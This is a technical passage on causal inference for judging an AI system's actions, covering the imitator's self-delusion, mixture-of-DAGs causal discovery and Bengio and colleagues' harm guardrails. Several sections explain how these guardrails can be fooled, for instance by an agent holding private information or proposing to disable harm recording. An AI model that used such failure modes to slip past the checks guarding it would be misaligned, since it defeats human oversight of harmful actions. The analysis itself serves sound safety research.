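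Choosing a deletion raises the risk by 10 points, as it does in each model. In the version where deletions have no effect, the probabilities are 18% and 42% when the action is observed, and both are 30% when it is chosen.

Subtracting one formula from the other gives the size of the gap:

P(h | a) − P(h | do(a)) = Σ w(M) · (a_M − ā) · P(h | a, M) / ā.

The sum is the covariance, across models, between the action rate and the risk with the action. For a deletion, the gap is −0.06/0.5 = −0.12, the 12 points between 35% and 23%. The gap disappears if the AI system acts equally often in every model, or if the action carries the same risk in every model.

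The gap can be widest when the AI system never acts in one of the models. Suppose it never deletes files in Model 2. Seeing a deletion then rules out Model 2, so the observed-action probability is Model 1's 15%. The chosen-action probability is still 35%, because Model 2 keeps its weight of one half. As with causal strength, this calculation uses the 55% risk that a deletion would carry in Model 2. Since no deletion happens there, the evaluator has to get that figure from knowledge of how deletions cause outages.

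### The prize-or-frog problem

An AI system can confuse the two probabilities when it reasons about its own actions. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains the error with a game in which one box holds a prize and another holds a frog, and each box is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A program learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records don't show how the expert knew.

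The program predicts the expert well. Before the expert moves, the program gives each box a probability of one half. Once the expert opens box 1, the program predicts with certainty that the prize is there, which is correct because the expert never makes a mistake.

Now the program has to play. It doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks a box at random, say box 1. If it treats this pick as it treated the expert's, Bayes' rule gives

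P(prize in box 1 | box 1 picked) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1.

The program is now certain of winning, and it would have been just as certain after picking box 2. Its real chance is one half. The chosen-action probability gets this right, because it leaves both locations at their original weights:

P(prize | do(box 1)) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½.

The location of the prize corresponds to the candidate model here. The expert always opens box 1 in one model and never opens it in the other, so the between-model association is as strong as possible. The records contain no case of the expert opening the wrong box, so the zero in the last formula comes from the rules of the game.

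The correction also depends on the direction of causation. If picking a box put the prize inside it, the program's certainty would be justified. The records would be the same in either case, so the program can't determine from them which formula to use.

Ortega and colleagues show the error's effect over time in a game with five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert plays the best machine on 60% of turns and each of the others on 10%. A program that doesn't know which machine is best imitates the expert for 20 turns. A program that treated its own plays as evidence settled mainly on a wrong machine in two of three sample runs, while one that treated them as interventions settled mainly on the best machine in all three.

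The first program gets stuck because it counts its own play as evidence of which machine is best. The expert plays the best machine six times as often as any other, so a play by the expert multiplies the odds that the chosen machine is the best, against any rival, by six. A turn without a payout should divide those odds by three. The program applies both factors to its own turns, so it doubles the odds after losing.

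To fix this, they drop the evidence from the program's own past actions and keep the evidence from the results. In the resulting strategy, called Thompson sampling, the program draws a hypothesis at random according to its current probability, then acts as the expert would if that hypothesis were true. To train a network to behave this way, they let it choose its own action and then have the expert, who can see the hidden fact, reveal the action it would have taken. The network is penalized for giving the expert's action a low probability, and the game continues from the network's own choice. They leave open how to do this with recorded demonstrations alone. If the network departs from the record, the record doesn't include what would have happened next, and another record that starts with the same move may come from a different hidden situation.

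Conditioning on the program's pick and intervening on it give the same answer if the program can observe where the prize is, or if no hidden factor influences both the expert's actions and the results. If the program's observations reveal the hidden fact almost completely, the error is negligible, just as a long log removes an evaluator's uncertainty about the model.

### Experiments on language models and smaller networks

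Language models learn from text by people who knew things that the text doesn't mention, so they may be prone to the same error. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that can only guess who wrote a research paper and outputs "Maxwell". The guess becomes part of the text the model is continuing, and the model may then continue as if the name came from a writer who knew the answer.

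The researchers tested for the error in a small transformer, the type of network behind language models. The network had to open a padlock by setting 15 switches, and the correct settings for five of them were chosen at random in each game. It learned from experts who knew the whole code, so it came to predict that the lock would open once it had set the last switches, whether or not its guesses were right. The researchers then retrained it on its own games, labelling the failures as failures, and a measure of the distance between its predictions and the truth fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The network opened the lock about as often as before (17% of the time, up from 16%), but it was better at predicting when it had failed.

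This kind of retraining needs a record of real outcomes, but it doesn't need an expert who can see the hidden fact. Ortega and colleagues warn that a model that learns from its own text without such a record will only confirm its delusions.

A related error is to misjudge an agent's later actions. Karwowski and Douglas (2025), in *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*, describe a mountain race with a fast path over a ridge and a slow one through a forest. The ridge path forks, and one branch leads to the finish while the other leads into a chasm. A program trained on runners who turn at random gives the ridge a 50% chance of success and the forest 75%. When asked to act like a successful runner, it takes the forest path 60% of the time, although it would always turn the right way on the ridge. They prove that retraining the program on its own runs reduces this mismatch. An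 evaluator who judges an action by what less capable systems did afterwards can make the same mistake.

Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, tested whether small transformers can distinguish observing a variable from setting it. In 50 invented worlds, a hidden confounder made two variables negatively associated, although raising the first would raise the second. The transformers had to predict the result of setting the first variable. They got the direction wrong in 29 worlds when their input contained only passive observations, in 19 when it mixed observations and interventions, and in 4 when it contained only interventions. Those 4 errors are no more than sampling noise would produce. Training on a larger share of interventional samples didn't correct the direction, but deleting the observations from the mixed input corrected it in 7 of the 9 worlds that could be scored. These networks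 answer questions about variables and take no actions, so the experiment doesn't show what they would infer from their own choices.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied how full-scale language models respond to their own past output in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. The models had to keep a running total of numbers from a list in the prompt. When the researchers planted mistakes in a model's earlier answers, it made more mistakes of its own a hundred turns in, and larger models were no less susceptible. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. One explanation is that a model infers from past mistakes that the text it is continuing comes from someone careless, which would resemble the imitator's error. However, the prompt contained everything needed for the task, so the study didn't test what a model infers about a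 hidden fact. A direct test would have a model make an uninformed guess, act on it, and then state how likely the guess is to be right.

### Causes, contexts and effective strategies

Philosophers encountered the same distinction when they tried to define causes in terms of probability. Nancy Cartwright opened a 1979 article with a letter from a teachers' insurance company, whose customers live longer than average. Buying a policy isn't an effective strategy for living longer, because the association comes from the kind of people who become customers.

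A real cause of harm can also seem to prevent it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Cartwright's example of a population in which smokers exercise more than other people. If exercise prevents more heart disease than smoking causes, smokers will have less heart disease overall, even though smoking raises the risk both for people who exercise and for people who don't. Cartwright therefore required a cause to raise the probability of its effect in every background context. A context fixes all the other causes of the effect except those through which the cause itself works.

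This condition is strict. Swallowing an acid poison would fail it as a cause of death, because the acid usually kills but may save someone who has also swallowed an alkali poison. John Dupré objected in 1984 that the condition excludes average effects. A treatment that causes heart disease only in people born prematurely would not count as a cause of it, even if a fair trial found more heart disease among treated patients. The encyclopedia agrees with Dupré, arguing that an average effect in a population is real even if it differs between subgroups.

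For an evaluator, the disagreement between Cartwright and Dupré matters when the candidate models give an effect opposite signs. Suppose a deletion adds 10 points to the outage risk in Model 1 and removes 2 in Model 2. With equal weights, the chosen-action probabilities of an outage differ by 4 points. Under Cartwright's condition, the deletion would not count as a cause of outages, while Dupré would accept the average. But Dupré's argument is weaker here than in medicine, where a large trial on a mixed population would find the average effect. A large trial on the company's servers would find either +10 or −2, because only one model is true, so the 4 points are an expectation and not the effect in either model.

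Choosing an action still requires an expectation. Brian Skyrms in 1980 and David Lewis in 1981 proposed rules for choosing under this kind of uncertainty, which became part of causal decision theory. The agent lists hypotheses about how the outcomes depend on its action, works out the action's value under each, and averages these values, weighted by the probability it gives each hypothesis before taking the action into account. If the only thing at stake is whether harm occurs, this average is the chosen-action formula. The formula doesn't include the action rates a_M, so evaluators who agree about the risks and the model weights will get the same answer even if they disagree about how often the AI system acts.

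### Blyth's challenge to the sure-thing principle

Colin Blyth argued in 1972 that Simpson's paradox is a counterexample to the sure-thing principle, which Leonard Savage had stated in 1954. Under this principle, people can ignore an unknown fact if learning it wouldn't change their preference. Suppose treated patients recover more often than untreated ones in each of two hospitals, but less often overall. A gambler who knew the hospital would rather bet on the recovery of a treated patient in either case, but a gambler who didn't know it should bet on an untreated one.

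A gambler can make the same bet on the pooled server runs, winning if an outage occurs in a run drawn at random from either the 500 with a deletion or the 500 without one. The gambler's odds are better with a deletion within each model (15% against 5% in one, 55% against 45% in the other) but worse with a deletion in the pool (23% against 37%).

Blyth was right about the bets, but Pearl replies in a 2016 blog post that they don't meet a condition the principle needs. Under his theorem, an action that raises the probability of an event in every subpopulation also raises it in the whole population, provided that the action doesn't change the subpopulations' relative sizes. In the server bet, Model 1 produced 80% of the runs in one group and 20% in the other, so switching groups changes the shares. When an engineer orders a deletion, each model's share stays at one half, so the theorem applies.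 Equal action rates rule out a reversal for the same reason.

Philosophers disagree about how to state the condition. Richard Jeffrey imagined a businessman who would buy a property whichever candidate won an election, but who may reasonably wait until after the vote because buying would help the candidate he dislikes. Jeffrey concluded in 1982 that the principle holds only if the action is statistically independent of the unknown event. Pearl considers this too strict and requires only that the action not influence the event, since the two can be associated without such influence. In the server mixture, deletions are associated with Model 1, so Jeffrey's condition fails under the mixture's probabilities. Pearl's condition holds because deleting files doesn't change the power supply. Pearl's version is more useful to an evaluator because it lets them conclude from the 10-point effect in each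 model that ordering a deletion is harmful on average.

### When the dependence is real evidence

One objection to the term "false dependence" is that the dependence is real. In the example where deletions have no effect, a deletion is still evidence of a good power supply, so the right forecast is 18%. An observer who ignored the deletion and kept forecasting 30% would do worse on average, with a mean squared error of 0.210 instead of 0.196.

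The objection is correct about forecasting. An informed system's action can reveal the information it acted on, and an observer should take that into account. If the AI system switches to backup power mainly when the main supply is poor, the switch is a good reason to have a technician ready. But these figures don't measure the action's effects, so ordering more deletions would not lower the outage rate from 42% to 18%.

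Even as a forecast, 18% is only as reliable as the evaluator's list of models, which pairs small disks with a good power supply and large disks with a poor one. If the evaluator adds two models with the opposite pairings and gives all four equal weight, the covariance is zero and the forecast is 30% with or without a deletion. If the evaluator chose the original pair merely to cover a range of possibilities, seeing a deletion is weak evidence about the power supply, even though the formula gives 18%.

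### Which probability should guide a choice

Evidential decision theory, which Jeffrey developed in the 1960s, recommends the action that would be the best news for the agent. It weights each hypothesis by its probability given the action, as the observed-action formula does. It might seem to favour deletions, because a 23% risk is better news than a 37% risk.

But those figures describe deletions that the AI system makes in response to disk size. If an engineer orders a deletion without knowing the disk size, the order is not evidence for either model. The engineer's probability of an outage is then 35% given an order to delete and 25% given an order not to. Deleting is therefore the worse choice under both evidential and causal decision theory.

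The two theories also agree about an AI system that reads the disk size before it acts. The reading identifies the model, and a deletion raises the risk by 10 points in either model. Once the system knows the reading, its action gives no further evidence about the model. Ellery Eells defended evidential decision theory with a similar argument, that agents who know their own reasons for acting learn nothing more from the act. The imitator in the prize-or-frog problem is mistaken under either theory, because it applies a probability that was true of the expert's picks to its own. A program that knows it picked at random should put its chance of a prize at one half.

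Evidential and causal decision theory still disagree when an agent's choice is evidence about the world even after the agent has considered everything it knows. The standard case is Newcomb's problem. A predictor that is right 90% of the time has put £1 million in a closed box if it expected the player to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The player may also take £1,000 from an open box. The expected payoff is £900,000 conditional on taking only the closed box and £101,000 conditional on taking both, so evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the money is already in place and the open box adds £1,000 whatever the closed box contains. Evidential theorists point out that players who take only the closed box usually leave richer, and causal theorists answer that those players were offered more to begin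 with.

According to the encyclopedia, an agent in such a case may be unsure whether its action counts as an intervention. An evaluator would face this problem only if the decision to allow an action were linked to which model is true in a way the evaluator's information didn't explain. Such a link is hard to imagine for disks and power supplies.

More often, the engineer decides after the AI system has asked to delete files. If the system asks as often as it would otherwise have deleted them, the request is evidence about the disks and moves the weights to 0.8 and 0.2. The engineer's answer adds no evidence, so the same weights apply to both options. The outage risk is 23% if the engineer agrees and 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 13% if the engineer refuses. The 37% risk applies to days when the system made no request, so comparing it with the 23% would wrongly favour deletion.

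## What recording more variables can and cannot fix

The adjustment formula requires the risk of harm in each candidate model. Evaluators who wrote the models have these figures, but a log pooled from several AI systems, or a simulation that didn't record which model produced each run, contains only mixed data. Evaluators usually deal with a suspected confounder by recording more variables and comparing only cases where those variables have the same values. This often fails in mixed data and can create new false links. But with enough of the right variables, an evaluator can separate the models.

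### The mixture graph

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from X to Y if X affects Y directly, in which case X is a parent of Y. No variable may affect itself through a chain of arrows. Association passes along a chain, X → Z → Y, and between two effects of a common cause, X ← Z → Y. Holding Z fixed, which means comparing only cases with the same value of Z, blocks both routes. When Z is a common effect, X → Z ← Y, X and Y are independent until we hold Z fixed. For example, a car may fail to start because of a dead battery or an empty tank. If it won't start and the tank turns out to be full, a dead battery becomes more likely.

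Saeed, Panigrahi and Uhler (2020) extend these rules to mixtures in *Causal Structure Discovery from Distributions Arising from Mixtures of DAGs*. They place the candidate models' graphs side by side, with one copy of each variable per model, and add a node for the model's identity. This node has an arrow to every copy of each variable whose conditional distribution (its probabilities given its parents) differs between models. They prove that two variables are independent in the mixture if no open path joins any copy of one to any copy of the other.

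In the server example where deletions have no effect, each model's graph has a node for deletions, a node for outages and no arrow between them. The deletion and outage rates both differ between the models, so the identity node has arrows to both variables, and the path deletion ← identity → outage is open. If the deletion rates were equal, the arrow to deletions would disappear and the path would no longer exist, which is the same condition the covariance formula gave.

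An open path doesn't guarantee dependence. Saeed and colleagues describe a variable that depends on another variable in one model and on nothing in the second, yet has the same overall distribution in both. An AI system could similarly take an action for different reasons in two models but equally often in both. The identity node then has an arrow to the action, but the two are independent. In Saeed and colleagues' example, changing a variance from 2 to 2.001 would restore the dependence, so they treat such cases as rare. Methods that infer graphs from data usually rely on the assumption, called faithfulness, that such cases never happen. The masking example violates faithfulness because a harmful deletion and an outage are independent in the mixture despite the open path between them.

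### Emergent pairs

*Separability Analysis for Causal Discovery in Mixture of DAGs* (Varıcı, Katz-Rogozhnikov and colleagues, 2024) calls two variables an emergent pair if no candidate graph has an arrow between them but they stay dependent in the mixture whatever other recorded variables an analyst holds fixed. Under faithfulness, any two unconnected variables whose conditional distributions both differ between models form an emergent pair, because the unrecorded identity node connects directly to both. Recording more variables of this kind adds emergent pairs without removing any. Twelve such variables, with no arrows among them, form 66 emergent pairs.

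*Interventional Causal Discovery in a Mixture of DAGs* (Varici, Katz and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by the same group, gives an example with two graphs and four variables. Between them, the graphs contain the arrows 1 → 2, 2 → 3, 3 → 2, 3 → 4 and 1 → 4. The arrows 2 → 3 and 3 → 2 must belong to different graphs because they point in opposite directions. Only variable 1 has the same distribution in both models.

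Variables 2 and 4 are an emergent pair because the identity node has an arrow to each. Variables 1 and 3 are also an emergent pair, although the identity node has no arrow to variable 1. In one of the graphs, variable 1 affects variable 3 through variable 2, so variables 1 and 3 are associated if the analyst does not hold variable 2 fixed. Holding variable 2 fixed blocks that chain but opens the path 1 → 2 ← identity → 3, because variable 2 is a common effect of variable 1 and the identity node.

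The same thing can happen on the servers. Suppose users upload a large file on half of days in both models, and uploads affect outages only by prompting the AI system to delete files. In Model 1, the system deletes files on 90% of days with an upload and 70% of days without one. In Model 2, the figures are 30% and 10%. The outage risks with and without deletion are the same as in the reversal example, so deletion raises the risk by 10 percentage points in each model. Averaging the two models with equal weights gives these outage rates.

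| | With an upload | Without an upload |
|---|---|---|
| All days | 31% | 29% |
| Days with a deletion | 25% | 20% |
| Days without a deletion | 40% | 35% |

The difference of 2 points on all days is correct, since uploads make deletions more common. Once the evaluator holds deletions fixed, the difference should fall to zero, but it rises to 5 points. This happens because a deletion without an upload is stronger evidence than a deletion with one for Model 1, where the system deletes files often and the power supply is good. An evaluator who trusted the last two rows would look for a second way in which uploads cause outages, although none exists.

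### Setting variables from outside

Setting a variable from outside, either to a fixed value or by a coin toss, removes every arrow into it in the mixture graph. This includes the arrow from the identity node, because the new rule is the same in every model. If a coin toss decides whether to delete files, the path deletion ← identity → outage is removed, so any remaining dependence means that deletions affect outages in at least one model.

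An evaluator who only wants to know whether the action has any effect on harm therefore needs to set just the action. To find out whether one variable affects another directly, the evaluator also has to block the indirect routes. Varici and colleagues prove that it is enough to set the suspected cause together with every parent of the effect in any of the graphs. The number of variables to set at once is then at most one more than the number of those parents, and some mixtures require that many.

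In the upload example, deletions are the only parent of outages, so the evaluator sets uploads and deletions together. The outage rate is then 35% with a deletion and 25% without one, whether or not there was an upload. In the four-variable example, variable 4 has two parents, 1 and 3, so by the general result, testing whether variable 2 affects variable 4 directly could require setting three variables. Setting 2 and 3 is enough here because variable 2 can affect variable 4 only through variable 3.

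Since analysts usually don't know the parents in advance, Varici and colleagues designed an algorithm to find them. It first sets each variable alone and records which others change, which identifies the direct and indirect causes of every variable. It then tests each variable's causes, starting with the nearest, by setting each one together with the parents already found. With n variables, this takes at most n² interventions, or 900 for 30 variables.

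That limit holds only if combining the graphs creates no loops. The arrows 2 → 3 and 3 → 2 form such a loop, and the algorithm has to set extra variables to break it. The limit then rises to 2n² − n interventions, or 1,770 for 30 variables. In simulated mixtures of three graphs with ten variables, the algorithm needed only about 1.5 extra variables on average. Even with 1,000 samples, nearly all of the arrows it reported were real, but it missed more arrows than with 10,000.

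The guarantees depend on the faithfulness assumption, which can fail even when someone sets the action. If a deletion has opposite effects in two models and they cancel out in the mixture, the algorithm reports no arrow. The algorithm also doesn't always reveal which arrows belong together. Suppose deletions can cause both outages and data loss. Even after every possible intervention, independence tests may not show whether both happen at the same site or at different sites, which an operator would need to know to decide which site to fix first.

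### Separating the models

Even without intervening, an evaluator may be able to separate the models using proxies, which are recorded variables that carry information about which model applies. Suppose a voltage meter reads "stable" on 90% of days in Model 1, where the power supply is good, and on 10% of days in Model 2. Within each model, its readings are unrelated to deletions and outages. The counts below are for 10,000 simulated days of the reversal example without uploads, again leaving out random variation.

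| | Meter reads stable | Meter reads unstable |
|---|---|---|
| Days with a deletion | 3,700 | 1,300 |
| Outages on those days | 595 (16.1%) | 555 (42.7%) |
| Days without a deletion | 1,300 | 3,700 |
| Outages on those days | 225 (17.3%) | 1,625 (43.9%) |

Holding the meter reading fixed removes most of the between-model association, but not all of it. A deletion still looks slightly protective in both columns, even though it raises the risk by 10 points in each model.

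But the evaluator can use the meter's error rates to work backward. Let x be the number of days in Model 1 with both a deletion and an outage, and y the number in Model 2. The first row of outages gives two equations:

0.9x + 0.1y = 595 and 0.1x + 0.9y = 555.

The solution is x = 600 and y = 550. The same calculation for all days with a deletion gives 4,000 in Model 1 and 1,000 in Model 2, so the outage risks with a deletion are 15% and 55%. For days without a deletion, the risks are 5% and 45%. The evaluator has recovered both models and can apply the adjustment formula to get the correct effect of 10 points. This calculation is much less reliable with a poor meter. Solving the equations means dividing by 0.8 if the meter is right 90% of the time, but by 0.1 if it is right 55% of the time, and the smaller divisor magnifies random variation in the counts much more.

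An evaluator who doesn't know the meter's error rates can estimate them by using three meters. Three yes/no variables have eight combinations, whose frequencies add up to one, so the data provide seven independent numbers. If the variables are independent within each of two models, there are also seven unknowns, which are one model weight and three rates in each model. Two variables provide only three numbers for five unknowns, so deletions and outages alone can't separate the models. *Causal Inference with Categorical Unobserved Confounder via Mixture Learning* (2026) shows how to use three or more such proxies to recover a hidden confounder, under suitable assumptions. Unlike an older approach, this method doesn't require the analyst to sort proxies by whether they relate to the action, the outcome or both.

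*Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (2026) points out that knowing the distribution of a hidden confounder is not enough to find an effect. An evaluator who recovers the model weights, and so learns that half of the days come from each server model, still doesn't know what a deletion does in either model.

### Requirements and cost

The three meters don't affect each other, but the variables in a real log often do. *Causal Inference Despite Limited Global Confounding via Mixture Models* (Gordon, Mazaheri and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm for this harder case. It chooses variables that are far apart in the causal graph and holds fixed each one's parents, children and children's other parents. The chosen variables are then independent within each model, as the meters are, so the algorithm can separate the models. It repeats this with different choices and combines the results.

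Each repetition may list the models in a different order, so the algorithm matches them by comparing a variable that appears in both lists. This doesn't identify which model in the world each label refers to, but the average effect can be calculated without that information because swapping the labels doesn't change the adjustment formula's result.

To use the algorithm, the analyst must know the causal graph, or at least a graph that includes all of its arrows. The analyst must also know an upper limit k on the number of models, because without one a mixture can fit any data. The models must differ enough in the chosen variables, and the most efficient published method for the separation step needs 3k − 3 variables that are independent within each model.

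The graph must also be sparse, so that the algorithm can find variables far enough apart. With two models and at most three neighbors per variable, the general guarantee requires 768 variables, but six are enough if the graph is a single chain.

The algorithm's running time grows exponentially with the square of the number of models. For two models and three neighbors, the worst-case bound also allows a small relative error in the separation step to grow by a factor of 24⁹, or more than two trillion. Gordon and colleagues present the algorithm as a proof that separation is possible, and an evaluator should treat it as one.

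Some practical results are more encouraging. *Incorporating Expert Knowledge into Bayesian Causal Discovery* (2025) tested methods on 100 simulated observations of 20 variables, half from each of two graphs. A method that looked for a single graph failed, but one that allowed for a mixture sorted the observations into groups and inferred the graphs about as well as if it had known which graph each observation came from. But it can be hard to estimate the number of models. *On Theoretical Identifiability of Discrete Latent Causal Graphical Models* (2025) reports that an existing method often found two components in data that had as many as eight. An evaluator who assumes too few models would still be averaging over different ones.

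### When the log identifies the model

If a context variable fully reveals the model, as the name of the site does in a pooled log, none of this is necessary. Holding that variable fixed leaves only the association within each model, which removes any false link between deletions and outages. The variable is an exception to the rule about emergent pairs because it determines the model exactly, which violates faithfulness.

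Saeed and colleagues illustrate what is lost without group labels, using gene activity data from 261 ovarian cancer patients in two groups with different survival rates. They pooled the data and applied a standard algorithm that allows for hidden causes. It identified genes whose behavior seemed to differ between the groups, most often BIRC3, which is already known to be disrupted in ovarian cancer. An earlier method that used the labels could also show which links between genes differed.

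A label can be finer than necessary. If a log covers 50 sites but there are only two kinds of power supply, analysing each site separately leaves little data on each. Gordon and colleagues suggest that an analyst might then ignore the site names and look for a hidden variable with fewer values. The evaluator could also group the sites by power supply, if someone has checked which kind each site has. A simulation doesn't have this trade-off, because the program can label every run.

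## Harm guardrails that average over theories

A guardrail is a check that blocks an action when the action's estimated harm passes a threshold. The check must be complete before the AI system acts, often while several candidate models still fit the data. Bengio and colleagues (2024) call these candidate models theories. They compare a guardrail that averages the harm over all theories with guardrails that search for a pessimistic theory among the plausible ones.

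### What the averaged prediction assumes

The averaging guardrail computes

P(h | x, D) = Σ P(M | D) · P(h | x, M, D),

where D is the data so far, M is a theory, and x is the context, meaning the current state and the action under consideration. The general rule of probability has P(M | x, D) where this formula has P(M | D). Bengio and colleagues get from one to the other by assuming that the context and the theory are independent given the data.

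This assumption can easily fail, because the theories may include the policy an agent used to choose its actions. If two theories contain different policies, a proposal from that agent is evidence about which theory is true, and the averaged prediction leaves that evidence out.

In an extreme, constructed example of this error, an agent can play one of two slot machines. Theory 1 gives machine 1 a 60% chance of exploding and machine 2 a 10% chance, Theory 2 gives the reverse, and each theory has a weight of one half. The more dangerous machine also pays more, and the agent knows which one it is, so it always proposes playing that machine. Every proposal therefore has a 60% chance of causing an explosion, but the averaged prediction is 35% for either machine. A guardrail with a 40% threshold would allow every proposal.

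The averaged prediction can also overstate the risk. In the server example where a deletion adds 10 percentage points to the risk in both models, the AI system asks to delete files mostly when the power supply is good. The averaged prediction for a deletion is 35%, but the correct forecast after a request is 23%. In general, the averaged prediction is too low if the AI system proposes an action mainly where it is dangerous, and too high if mainly where it is safe.

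Updating the theories' weights to reflect the AI system's proposal corrects the forecast, but a fixed threshold can still lead to bad decisions. Suppose the threshold is 30%. When the system proposes a deletion, the updated risk is 23% and the guardrail allows it, although refusing would cut the risk to 13%. When the system proposes to leave the files alone, the updated risk is 37% and the guardrail blocks the proposal, although forcing a deletion would raise the risk to 47%. In both cases the guardrail picks the riskier option even though its forecast is accurate. It should instead compare the risk of allowing the proposal with the risk of refusing it under the same updated weights, as in the case of an engineer answering a request.

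### The exploding-bandit experiment

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on an agent playing a slot machine with ten arms. The agent can make up to 25 pulls per episode. Each arm has ten yes/no features that the agent can see, and a hidden reward vector determines which features count toward the reward. An arm's average reward is the number of its features that count, and each pull adds random noise with a variance of 1. The features and the vector are random and change every episode. The agent starts with equal weight on all 1,024 possible vectors and updates these weights after each reward.

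The harm is an explosion, which ends the episode. It happens when a single reward exceeds a limit, which the researchers set at roughly the average reward expected from the best of the ten arms. The arms with the highest rewards are therefore the most dangerous, as when a company's profits conflict with safety.

The agent is more likely to choose arms with a higher expected reward under its current beliefs, by a factor of about 1.65 for each extra unit. Before each pull, a guardrail removes every arm whose estimated risk of an explosion is above a threshold. If no arm is left, the episode ends. The experiment compared four kinds of guardrail.

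| Guardrail | Estimated risk of an arm |
|---|---|
| Averaging | The average over all vectors, using their current weights |
| Worst-case (Proposition 4.5) | The highest risk among a set of plausible vectors |
| Single-theory (Proposition 3.3) | The risk under the vector with the largest product of weight and risk |
| Cheating | The risk under the true vector |

Over 10,000 episodes, the cheating guardrail had almost no explosions when the threshold was low enough. At a threshold of 10% it had many, because the risks add up. With a 10% risk on each pull, 25 pulls would end in an explosion 93% of the time. The averaging guardrail had no explosions at low thresholds but many at higher ones, and it generally earned less than the cheating guardrail.

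The worst-case guardrail's results depended on a parameter, α, that controls how many vectors count as plausible. With α near 1, it rarely rejected an arm and explosions were frequent. With α near 0, it rejected almost every arm, so there were few explosions and little reward. At intermediate values, it performed much like the averaging guardrail, slightly better in some settings and slightly worse in others. The single-theory guardrail was about as cautious as the worst-case one with a low α.

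On these results, averaging looks like a reasonable choice. But the independence assumption holds in this experiment by design. The agent chooses arms according to its beliefs about the reward vector, and it forms those beliefs from past pulls and rewards that the guardrail also has. Given this shared record, the probability of choosing an arm is the same whichever vector is true:

P(a | D, v) = P(a | D) for every vector v.

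The agent's choice therefore adds no evidence about the vector, so averaging can't cause a false dependence or a reversal. The same is true of any mixture of models with equal action rates.

This equality would not hold if the agent had a private clue about the vector. The agent would tend to pull the arms with the highest actual rewards, so each choice would be a sign of danger, as with the two slot machines. The experiment provides little evidence of how the averaging guardrail would perform against such an agent. A real AI system may well have information that its guardrail lacks, such as the contents of a file or a sensor reading.

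### Taking the highest harm

The worst-case guardrail ranks the theories from highest to lowest weight. It keeps a theory if that theory's weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of the theory and all those ranked above it. It then uses the highest probability of harm that any theory it kept assigns to the proposed action.

This rule never reverses an ordering on which all the plausible theories agree. Suppose that action a is more harmful than action b in every theory in the set S, and let M′ be the theory in S that gives b its highest probability of harm. Then

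max P(h | a, M) ≥ P(h | a, M′) > P(h | b, M′) = max P(h | b, M),

where both maxima run over the theories in S. The first step holds because a maximum is at least as large as any single value, and the second because every theory in S, including M′, ranks a above b. For the server example, the rule gives 55% for a deletion and 45% for no deletion, which is the correct order. If an action has no effect in any theory, the same reasoning gives it equal scores with and without the action, so there is no false dependence either.

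The proof requires the same set S for both actions, and Proposition 4.5 meets this condition because its set depends only on past data. Rebuilding the set after each proposal can reverse the order of the two actions' risks, even though the rule still takes a maximum. Suppose α = 0.3 and the two server models start with equal weights, so both are in the set. A proposal to delete the files moves the weights to 0.8 and 0.2, which removes Model 2 and leaves a highest risk of 15%. A proposal to leave the files alone removes Model 1 instead and leaves a highest risk of 45%, so deletion appears safer.

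The proposition is that if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is always in the set. The estimated harm is then never below the true harm. Bengio and colleagues prove this by showing that the true theory's weight has probability at most δ of ever falling below δ times its starting value. The proof doesn't require independent observations, so it covers an agent that changes its behaviour as it learns.

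Each vector in the bandit experiment starts with a weight of 1/1,024, so this guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00005 for 95% confidence. In the experiment, a guardrail with a very low α blocked nearly every arm, but a larger α gives less protection. In a further test, an agent pulled arms at random with no guardrail and no explosions to stop it. For arms with a true risk of 50%, the worst-case estimate with a large α was usually too low.

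Ranking the two options correctly also doesn't help if the guardrail blocks both. The scores of 55% and 45% are both above a threshold of 30%, so the guardrail would block both deleting the files and leaving them alone. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might reduce it.

Worst-case scoring has a clearer advantage when past data can't separate two theories. Suppose one theory defines "harm" as harm that has occurred, and the other as harm that someone has recorded. As long as the records are accurate, both theories fit the data equally well, so their relative weights never change. Then an AI system proposes to disable the recording. If harm is certain under the first theory, which has only a tenth of the weight, and the second theory predicts no recorded harm, averaging gives a risk of 10%, while a worst-case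 guardrail that includes both theories gives 100%.

### A rule that picks one theory

The single-theory guardrail is easier to compute. For each action, it finds the theory with the largest product of weight and harm, then uses the harm that theory predicts. Because it may choose different theories for different actions, it can reverse an ordering that all the theories agree on. The figures below are a constructed example.

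| | Theory 1 (weight 0.6) | Theory 2 (weight 0.4) | Estimated harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from action a | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Weight × harm | 0.30 | 0.28 | |
| Harm from action b | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Weight × harm | 0.24 | 0.26 | |

Action a is more harmful than action b in both theories, but the guardrail's estimate for a is lower. With a threshold of 0.60, the guardrail would allow a and block b. Averaging with these fixed weights gives 0.58 for a and 0.50 for b, and the worst-case rule gives 0.70 for a and 0.65 for b, so both methods correctly rank a as more harmful.

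This doesn't contradict Proposition 3.3, which only guarantees that the estimate will eventually stay at or above the true harm if the observations are independent and come from a fixed source. The proposition gives no figure for how much data this takes. If Theory 1 is true, the estimates of 0.50 and 0.65 are already valid upper bounds on the true values of 0.50 and 0.40, but they are in the wrong order.

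More data would soon correct this reversal, which occurs only while Theory 1's weight is between about 58% and 62%, but some reversals are permanent. Suppose the true theory gives action a a harm probability of 0.1% and action b a harm probability of zero, while a rival theory gives 95% for a and 90% for b. Once the rival's weight falls below about one in a thousand, the rule uses the true theory for a and estimates 0.1%. For b, the true theory's product is always zero, so the rule uses the rival however small its weight becomes, and estimates 90%. An evaluator who used these scores to choose between the actions would then pick a, the more dangerous one, however much more data came in.

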